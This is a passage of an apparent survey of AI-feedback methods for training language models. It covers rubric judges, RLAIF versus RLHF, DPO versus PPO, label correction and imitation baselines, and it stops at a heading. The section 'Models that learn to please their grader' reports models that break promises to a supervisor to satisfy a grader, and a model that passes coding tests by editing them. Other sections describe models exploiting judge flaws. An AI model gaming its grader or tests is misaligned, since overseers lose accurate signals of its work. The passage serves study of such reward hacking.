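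The damage also varied by subject. Two judge models compared replies without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's replies to those of the model trained on weighted sums.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical replies worse and the writing better after training. They disagreed almost completely about science, so a single judge's verdict without a rubric is not a reliable standard either.

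Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that the harm grew with longer training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the replies. On difficult medical conversations, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had only been too generous, its scores would have been higher throughout, but the two scores wouldn't have moved in opposite directions.

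They reduced the decline by removing a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on the same easy points every time. They scored all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores hardly changed, so developers who can check with a better judge and stop at the peak would gain little from this method.

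Other recent work tries to improve the rubrics or the judging. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing flaws in rubrics before training begins. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model's rubrics covered only around two of the roughly six criteria that experts had written for each prompt. Reinforcement learning intended to improve the rubric writer also made its criteria more generic, which weakens the main advantage of writing them for each prompt. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses judges that give high scores to replies that merely claim to be correct. Its remedy is to regrade those replies with a judge that must quote supporting text for criteria about content.

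### Updating the judge during training

Another approach is to correct the judge as the model learns to exploit it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes training a model against a cheap judge until an expert's scores began to fall. The expert then critiqued the model's latest replies in writing, and the researchers used these critiques to update the judge before resuming training. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert, so the study shows how to use fewer expert judgments but doesn't test how well the method works with people.

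They measured success against a model trained directly on the expert's scores. For Qwen3-8B writing short stories, training against the unimproved judge achieved 8% of that model's gain. Putting the expert's critiques into a rubric for the judge raised this to 35%, using about a fiftieth of the expert judgments that direct training needed. Later revisions of the rubric added little. Fine-tuning the judge on the full critiques achieved about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgments, and 100% with a third. Judges trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit, so the reasons in the critiques mattered.

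When Claude Haiku 4.5 planned research experiments, the rubric did no better than the unimproved judge, which had already achieved 39%. Fine-tuning the judge again recovered the full gain, this time with a tenth of the expert judgments. In both settings, a written rubric captured only part of what the expert knew.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can exploit a scoring flaw because training reinforced the behaviour, even if it has no concept of being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that follows the developers' intentions.

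To tell the two apart, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, implying that the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader for, leadership against})-R(\text{grader against, leadership for}).$$

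A positive value means the model favours the grader's preferences over the developers'. The documents had to describe both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that the developers shared them. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because stating them there might have let the model detect that it was being tested.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the work. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In tests of coding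 style, conflicts involving the grader also had more effect on later versions, while the effect of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. When choosing between two coding styles, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original, so the effect varies widely between models.

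The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have had side effects. Both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer in the early version of o3, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Nobody in this study trained a model on checklists or on ratings of emotional support, so it is unknown whether such training has the same effect. If it does, better average scores from the same judge would not reveal it.

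## AI feedback compared with human feedback

Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat 70B, but that is weak evidence about AI feedback. Zephyr was trained with AI labels and DPO, and Llama 2 Chat with human labels and reinforcement learning, so either difference could explain the result. A fair test of the labels would keep the training method fixed and change only whether a human or an AI picks the better reply.

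Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the first kind of test at Google in 2023. They had a model judge pairs of replies that people had already judged. They then trained one model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, using the same reinforcement learning for both. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue and avoiding harmful ones. All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family, which is now several generations old. They trained the smallest version, XS, and used the largest, L, as the judge.

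### From a prompt to a soft label

The judge's prompt for summaries described the task, showed a post with two numbered summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token was "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of both tokens to sum to one, rather than just taking the likelier token. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second.

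When language models compare two replies, they often favour one position, first or second, regardless of content. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position twice. The table compares this rate with how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position chosen twice |
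|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

When the largest judge chose the same position twice, it was nearly always the first. The two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

The remedy was to average the soft labels from the two orders. Suppose a judge strongly favours whichever summary comes second. It gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A is second, but only 0.2 when B is second. The average for A is 0.55, which shows a slight preference for A. Picking a single winner each time would have given A in one order and B in the other.

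Testing both orders of each pair is still necessary with newer AI judges. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, is slightly biased towards the first reply. The paper's evaluation also used both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

Next, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the soft labels. If $p$ is the judge's probability for the first reply and $\Delta$ is the first reply's reward minus the second's, the loss for a pair is

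$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss for a soft label $p$ is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two responses. The best gap is therefore about 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and about 2.9 for a label of 0.95. With an ordinary label, $p=1$, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if the judge rated the two responses almost equally. Soft labels thus limit how much the reward model learns from such close comparisons.

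Some prompt changes raised the AI judge's agreement with human preferences. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions brought it to 78.0%. On helpful dialogue, most prompts gave between 67% and 69%. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, where two of them raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations also lowered agreement.

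### Similar results from human and AI labels

Human evaluators then ranked the trained models' replies without knowing which labels each model was trained on. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of replies. The table shows how often they preferred the first model named in each row. SFT is the starting model, before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Same length | Helpful dialogue | Same length |
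|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. The "same length" columns show the estimated results if both replies had been equally long. Both trained models wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model, and much of their lead on summaries came from this extra length. Correcting for length hardly changes the comparison between AI and human labels.

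For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each reply separately because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 64% of replies harmless for the SFT model, 76% for the model trained with human labels, and 88% for the model trained with AI labels. This is a significant advantage for AI feedback, but the measure is narrow because a refusal normally counts as harmless and the evaluators did not rate these replies for helpfulness.

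Models with equal win rates can still differ in style. Lee and colleagues noticed in reading the summaries that the model trained with human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the one trained with AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these patterns may have been due to chance.

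### Why imperfect agreement can be enough

It may seem odd that a judge that disagrees with people on nearly a third of helpful-dialogue pairs can train an equally good model. Part of the explanation is that human labels contain mistakes too. People who judged the summaries agreed with one another only 73–77% of the time. If two people err independently and equally often, 75% agreement implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. A judge with error rate $e$ would then agree with a person's label in a share

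$$0.85(1-e)+0.15e$$

of cases. For this to equal 69%, the figure for helpful dialogue, $e$ has to be about 23%, not 31%. This borrows the human error rate from summaries, so it is only an illustration. The judge's 78% on summaries is also less impressive than it looks beside the human figure, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

Random labeling errors weaken the training signal more than they bias it, and a reward model can learn the pattern behind the labels while ignoring some of the noise. The smallest judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet a reward model trained on its labels agreed with them on 66.4% of separate pairs. The final model trained with the smallest judge beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained with the largest judge. After controlling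 for length, both rates were 59%.

Many disagreements probably also involve pairs of replies that are similar in quality, where choosing the worse one does little harm. None of this helps against a consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

An AI judge's agreement with human labels matters, but it doesn't reliably predict which trained model people will prefer. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers that differed only in the prompt given to the judge. The judge agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time with the first prompt and 78.0% with the second. People preferred the second summariser in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after controlling for length. However, its reward model matched human labels less often than the first summariser's, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%. Two summarisers are too few to show whether the judge's agreement or the reward model's is the better predictor,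 but the results suggest that developers should test the trained model itself before trusting either.

### Scoring replies without a reward model

A reward model learns from replies that the starting model wrote, so its scores become less reliable as the language model's replies drift away from those examples. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the judge score every new reply during training, a method they call direct RLAIF. The judge rates the reply from 1 to 10, and its score is the average weighted by probability:

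$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i).$$

If the judge gives a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Rescaling this score to run from −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36. Averaging distinguishes between replies that would otherwise all receive a 7.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, a model trained directly on the judge's scores beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on summaries 74% of the time. A model trained using a reward model built from the same judge's labels beat it 68% of the time. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after controlling for length. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring won 66% of comparisons with SFT even though the judge and the starting model were the same, so a model can sometimes recognise a better reply than it usually writes.

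Direct scoring avoids the reward model's errors, but training can still exploit the judge's errors, as it did in the work on rubrics. The judge also has to run throughout training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest one to reduce computation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* instead keeps the reward model and corrects it for the drift in the language model's replies. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, this method had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

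### The cost of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. Comparing two summaries took about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the AI model evaluated each pair twice. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this cost about $0.06. A commercial annotation service would have charged about $0.67 for the same comparison, which was 304 words long.

Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the judge or training the annotators, and experts would have cost more than the service. The estimate also assumes that a human label and an AI label are equally useful, which fits these summaries but not every task.

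### DPO against online reinforcement learning

Research on the training method mostly compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. PPO limits how far each update can move the language model and, unlike standard DPO, is an online method.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods using the same starting models and the same preference data, with up to 60,908 pairs per dataset. PPO did better on average with every dataset. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The two methods were about equal on instruction-following overall, although PPO scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. With pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, only PPO improved on the SFT model.

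Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also found that PPO won, on tasks ranging from dialogue to competitive programming. DPO can shift probability to replies that nobody has judged, and they used a small example to show why PPO is less prone to this. Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B half the time each and never gives reply C, and the only preference pair favours A over B. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

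$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has a loss of zero, even though nobody has judged C. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the reference model rules this out, because the reference model never gives C. Real language models give almost every reply some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty only discourages replies like C.

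In a simulation of eight prompts with eight possible replies each, DPO raised the probability of one reply that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some replies outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its penalty applies to replies the model currently writes, while DPO's loss covers only the pairs in its dataset.

Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO worked better when the replies in the data were closer to the model's own. Zhang, Eack and Chen's counselling model likewise gained most when they added online pairs to DPO. PPO is harder to set up. Its results depended on large batches, a reference model that changed slowly during training, and normalising the advantages, which measure how much better a reply scored than expected. A developer with limited computing power and pairs that closely match the model's own replies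 has good reason to start with DPO. PPO is more attractive for coding and other difficult tasks, provided that the reward model is sound.

More recent results suggest that fresh replies don't always help much. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested offline and online versions of IPO, which trains a model to beat the reference model's replies without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. On summaries, the offline and online versions had win rates of 65.7% and 65.6% with one judge model, and 63.6% and 67.7% with another. Ordinary offline DPO scored about 72% with both judges. Most of the labels in this experiment came from a deliberately biased judge, and fresh replies don't correct that bias.

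### Mixing a few human labels with many AI labels

Combining AI and human labels seems sensible if AI labels are cheap and human labels are more trustworthy. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest approach by training one reward model on both kinds of label for summaries. The resulting summariser beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a summariser trained on human labels alone, and people liked the two summarisers equally in a direct comparison. The AI labels had little to add because the team already had plenty of human labels. Adding human data to GPT-4's ratings did help UltraRM.

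At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared the options more directly in *RLTHF*. They ran DPO with four sets of labels for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and for Reddit summaries. The table shows each model's win rate against SFT, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
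| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, AI labels were nearly as good as human ones, as in Lee and colleagues' study. On dialogue, training on human labels improved on SFT, but training on AI labels did not. Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback worked as well as human feedback on dialogue too, but they trained online and treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks. AI labels that match human labels on one task with one method may therefore not match them on another task or with another method.

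The targeted method, RLTHF, finds suspect pairs by training a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and checking where the model's scores contradict them. If most labels follow a consistent pattern, a pair that breaks the pattern is more likely to have the wrong label. The method automatically reverses the labels of the most extreme cases, and people relabel the next most suspect pairs. A new reward model then learns from these corrections and from the labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

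Without human corrections, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when corrections were included. When the researchers included the corrections but neither gave them extra weight nor left out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because a few hundred good labels have little influence among thousands of mediocre ones.

Surprisingly, using human labels for only 6–7% of the data worked better than using them for all of it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human labels, which their method filters out. The comparison is not quite even, however, because a reward model relabelled the data only for the targeted version. Relabelling the fully human-labelled data might have improved its results too. The reward models in the Microsoft tests also matched about 90% of the test labels, whereas Lee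 and colleagues' human-trained reward models reached only 72–79% on similar data. The labels in the Microsoft tests were therefore probably cleaner than ordinary human judgements, and the method may gain less in practice.

### Correcting the judge's bias

Xia and colleagues leave the AI labels as they are and correct the loss. They have the judge label the trusted pairs too, which shows how much its labels distort the loss. If $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the average DPO loss on the many AI-labelled pairs, and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ and $\ell_{\text{human}}$ are the average losses on the trusted pairs with each kind of label, the corrected loss is

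$$L_{\text{AI}}-(\ell_{\text{AI}}-\ell_{\text{human}}).$$

Suppose a model has learned to write long replies, and the AI judge is biased toward them. The model's loss might be 0.60 on the AI-labelled pairs. On the trusted pairs, it might be 0.58 with the judge's labels but 0.66 with human labels. Adding this difference of 0.08 to the first loss gives a corrected loss of 0.68, so the model no longer benefits from the judge's bias. The full method also reweights the trusted pairs, because their replies often come from different models than those in the AI-labelled pairs.

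To test this, the researchers deliberately biased three judges, towards the first reply, towards longer summaries, and towards text to which the judge itself assigned high probability. The table compares DPO on mixed labels, the corrected version, and DPO on trusted labels alone. By default, 20% of the labels in the first two columns were trusted.

| Task | Mixed labels | Corrected | All trusted |
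|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered about half of the lost performance on film reviews and about a third on summaries and dialogue, though the gain on dialogue was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. On summaries, the correction still helped when only 5% of the labels were trusted, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. However, no people labelled the data for this study. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels and judged the win rates for summaries and dialogue, while a sentiment-scoring model did both for film reviews. The gains on summaries and dialogue were smaller but still positive when GPT-6 Luna was the judge.

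This kind of correction has a weakness when trusted labels are very scarce. The estimate of the judge's bias then depends on a handful of pairs, and collecting more AI labels doesn't make it more precise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little of the judge's bias in return for a steadier estimate. Their method sets a correction strength $a$ between 0 and 1, whose ideal value with plentiful AI labels is

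$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the judge's bias in the training update, $n$ is the number of trusted labels in a batch, and $S$ is the variance per trusted label that the AI labels can't remove. If $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1, the strength is about 0.33 with 50 trusted labels and 0.91 with 1,000. The method estimates suitable settings during training.

The researchers tested it by training reward models with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs and labels from four weaker models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. "Full correction" is an earlier method that removes all the bias on average.

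| Judge's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Simple mixing | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Simple mixing helped with the two better judges and did harm with the two worse ones, so a developer should measure how often a judge agrees with human labels before pooling its labels with them. The judge in the last row was an untrained model whose labels agreed with the trusted ones no more often than chance. Its labels should have contained nothing useful, yet ABC-Align gained five points over trusted labels alone. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from an effect on training that doesn't depend on the information in the judge's labels.

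ABC-Align also had the highest accuracy in a DPO experiment on UltraFeedback, at 72% when 5% of the labels were trusted, compared with 67% for simple mixing. But UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and Frankel and colleagues created the "AI" labels by reversing 10% of them at random. The experiment therefore tests the statistical correction but provides little evidence about how human and AI judgement differ.

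Most of these recent studies also use models to measure success, so human checks are valuable even when they are small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports one such check on a model trained by reinforcement learning. The majority verdict of four judge models favoured the trained model's reply in 63.3% of cases and the original model's in 13.3%. The majority of human annotators favoured the trained model's reply in 50.7% and the original's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Both the judge models and the annotators preferred the trained model overall, but the annotators more often saw no difference. The annotators were not experts, so the check is weak evidence about specialised subjects.

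### Where human experts are still preferred

Lee and colleagues do not recommend replacing human feedback in every field. They consider human experts who follow strict labelling rules the gold standard for medicine, law and employment, where mistakes can seriously harm people. Training can also amplify an AI judge's biases. In counselling, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians much less about safety than about empathy.

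Experts are also useful where the right answer depends on local knowledge. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that companies often adapt a model to their own rules, and that the cases a general judge gets wrong are often the ones that matter most for this adaptation. Privacy rules may prevent an outside developer from reading all the data, leaving only the company's own specialists to check the difficult cases.

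Since expert time is expensive, researchers have studied how best to spend it. Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF describes methods that choose both the pair and the annotator. Some of them give each annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ and write the chance of choosing the better reply as

$$\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big),$$

where $y_1$ is the better reply. For a reward gap of 1, someone with a reliability of 1 chooses correctly 73% of the time, and someone with a reliability of 3 does so 95% of the time. Many of these methods assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject, which is unrealistic for specialists. Nor can reliability scores settle disagreements of principle, like the psychiatrists' over suicide and self-harm. In such cases someone has to decide whose standard the model should follow before more labels can help.

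## Whether preference training adds to imitation

A judge model that can choose the better of two replies can usually write a good reply itself, and another model can learn to imitate it. Comparisons of human and AI labels leave out this simpler option. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that early results overstated the value of AI feedback because researchers rarely compared it with imitating the judge. The usual SFT datasets, including the one used for Zephyr, contained replies from GPT-3.5, while the feedback in the next stage came from the stronger GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage might therefore have come only from GPT-4 being a better source than GPT-3.5.

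Imitation may also take less compute. To compare two replies, a language model has to read the prompt and both replies, which can take more compute than writing a single reply. People, by contrast, usually find comparing easier than writing.

### Imitating the judge's own replies

Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used them to train pretrained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in three ways:

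- imitation of GPT-3.5's replies to all the prompts
- imitation of GPT-3.5's replies to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the judge
- imitation of GPT-4's replies to all the prompts

The 10% split was based on a test with Llama 7B, in which the first imitation data helped a lot and adding more helped very little. A tenth of the prompts therefore gave DPO a sound starting point and left most of the data for feedback.

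Two other choices favoured AI feedback. Each preference pair contained one reply from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, because this worked better than two replies from the model. The judge that labelled the pairs also graded the trained models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, using the same prompt.

Training on GPT-4's feedback after imitating GPT-3.5 raised win rates by more than ten points over imitation alone for every model except Llama 7B, which gained much less. But simply imitating GPT-4's replies matched or beat this two-stage training for every model, and the results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When the first stage also used GPT-4's replies, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

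The grading may have helped imitation too, because GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output. The experiment also relied on one test of general instructions. It is a strong reason to include imitation of the judge as a baseline, but it can't show that imitation is as good as preference training for every purpose.

### Swapping the preference pairs

Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference pairs of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to find out why Llama had gained so little. If Llama's own replies had been too poor to learn from, Mistral's should have helped. The table shows the final win rates.

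| Starting model | Pairs with Llama 7B's replies | Pairs with Mistral 7B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the preference pairs moved each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, while changing the model moved it by 23.5 points. Llama's win rate stayed well below Mistral's even when Llama was trained on Mistral's pairs, and training Mistral on Llama's pairs lowered its win rate only slightly.

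This suggests that a developer could reasonably reuse preference pairs containing one model's replies to train a different starting model, but shouldn't expect the same gains. Muffin's gains also varied widely among its five chatbots, although all of them were trained with the same loss.

The table gives final win rates, which include any lead Mistral had before DPO. The evidence that Llama's gain was small comes from the separate comparison with imitation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model's pretraining limits how much it can improve by learning to tell better replies from worse ones, but they did not test this explanation.

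### When the student never writes a good reply

Sharma and colleagues use a small simulation to show how imitation can outperform preference training. The simulation is a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of 100 actions and receives that action's reward. The actions stand for possible replies. The teacher's picks cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student's around the 40th.

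For imitation, the student learns from 500,000 actions chosen by the teacher. For preference training, the student chooses 500,000 pairs of actions itself, and the true reward determines which action in each pair is better. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates each action's reward from these pairs. The formula DPO starts from, with $\beta=0.1$, gives the best new distribution by scaling up the student's probabilities for actions with high rewards. Preference training improved the student, but imitation gave a clearly higher average reward.

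Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the student's picks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 ranks, and the reward rises evenly from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. Each rank is then worth about 0.01. For a bell curve, the formula shifts the centre by the variance times the reward per rank, divided by $\beta$:

$$\frac{10^2\times0.01}{0.1}=10\text{ ranks}.$$

Preference training moves the student from the 40th percentile to the 50th, while imitation takes it to about the 80th. Cutting $\beta$ to 0.025 would in theory also move the student to the 80th percentile. But only about 30 of its million sampled picks would have been above that level, so the estimated rewards there would rest on almost no data, and training would probably exploit their errors.

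A better student could reverse the result. Imitation copies the teacher's poor picks along with its good ones, whereas preference training concentrates on the picks with the highest estimated reward. If the student sometimes produces replies above the 80th percentile, preference training can reinforce those replies, which are better than the teacher's average.

The simulation doesn't fully explain the results with language models, because the preference pairs in those experiments included a teacher's reply. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs contained plenty of good replies, yet DPO still added little, so a shortage of good replies can't have been the only problem.

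Sharma and colleagues argue that replacing people with a model in the standard RLHF process may be a poor use of that model, in both performance and cost. They do not extend this claim to human feedback, whose gains over imitation are well documented, perhaps because people often write worse answers than the ones they prefer. They also expect AI feedback to work well if the pairs include a wide enough range of good replies and the labels are accurate.

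### Pairs of weak replies

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference training can help when there is no better teacher to imitate. The hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer one weak reply over an even weaker one, although imitating the better of the two would make the model worse. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the replies.

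For a first test, they removed from UltraFeedback all replies by models that were about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama 3 models on the rest, either by imitating the chosen replies or by running DPO on the pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
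| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO were small, but imitation did serious damage with the same chosen replies.

A second experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. The 3B model normally wrote 5.9 per reply. Imitating replies with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-section replies as chosen and two-section replies as rejected raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels cut it to 1.1, while pairs with three sections on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond both examples. This is useful when the chosen replies differ by being more accurate, but it can also exaggerate a trivial habit.

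A third experiment, again on general quality, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own replies over those of the 3B model, so no chosen reply could be better than what it already wrote. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own replies instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference labels lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is slight, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that the gain came from the difference between the replies, not from DPO in general.

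### Replacing a strong judge with model size

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for full training from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference data covered 271,000 prompts, with replies from models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o had scored the replies at a cost of about $10,000.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write every chosen reply and the next smaller model in the same family write every rejected one. They used no large models and no judge. When a 3B model wrote the chosen replies, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. The table shows average scores across 11 benchmarks.

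| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own score | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. On another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the same pair raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0. That model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

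In some areas, the chosen model was stronger than the averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and Tülu-3-8B-SFT only 31.2, so Tülu's score of 42.6 after DPO was still below its teacher's. Llama 3.2 3B is a clearer example of a teacher being exceeded. It scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, just below the starting model's 76.0, and training on its pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

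Geng and colleagues also trained on replies from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, using GPT-4o's scores to measure the average difference in quality within each pair. Results improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the starting model to prefer the 72B model's replies to those of either the 32B or the 14B model made it worse. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies fell during that training, which may be especially harmful when even the rejected reply is better than what the model normally writes.

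Model size was a surprisingly good substitute for the judge. Always preferring the 3B model's reply to the 1.5B model's matched GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of pairs. After DPO on these pairs, the average score was 63.4 with the labels based on size and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o's labels led to a better score on TruthfulQA, 62.4 against 57.7, so a judge may still be useful for particular qualities.

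How often labels based on model size match known correct answers depends on the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares them in pairs where only one reply was right. The larger model had the right answer in 84.5–89.1% of these pairs for questions that required searching for information, but only about 66% for reasoning problems. Data from one pair of search models also made a stronger student worse. Labels based on size can therefore be wrong for many individual replies even when the larger model is better on average.

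### How two poor teachers can point the right way

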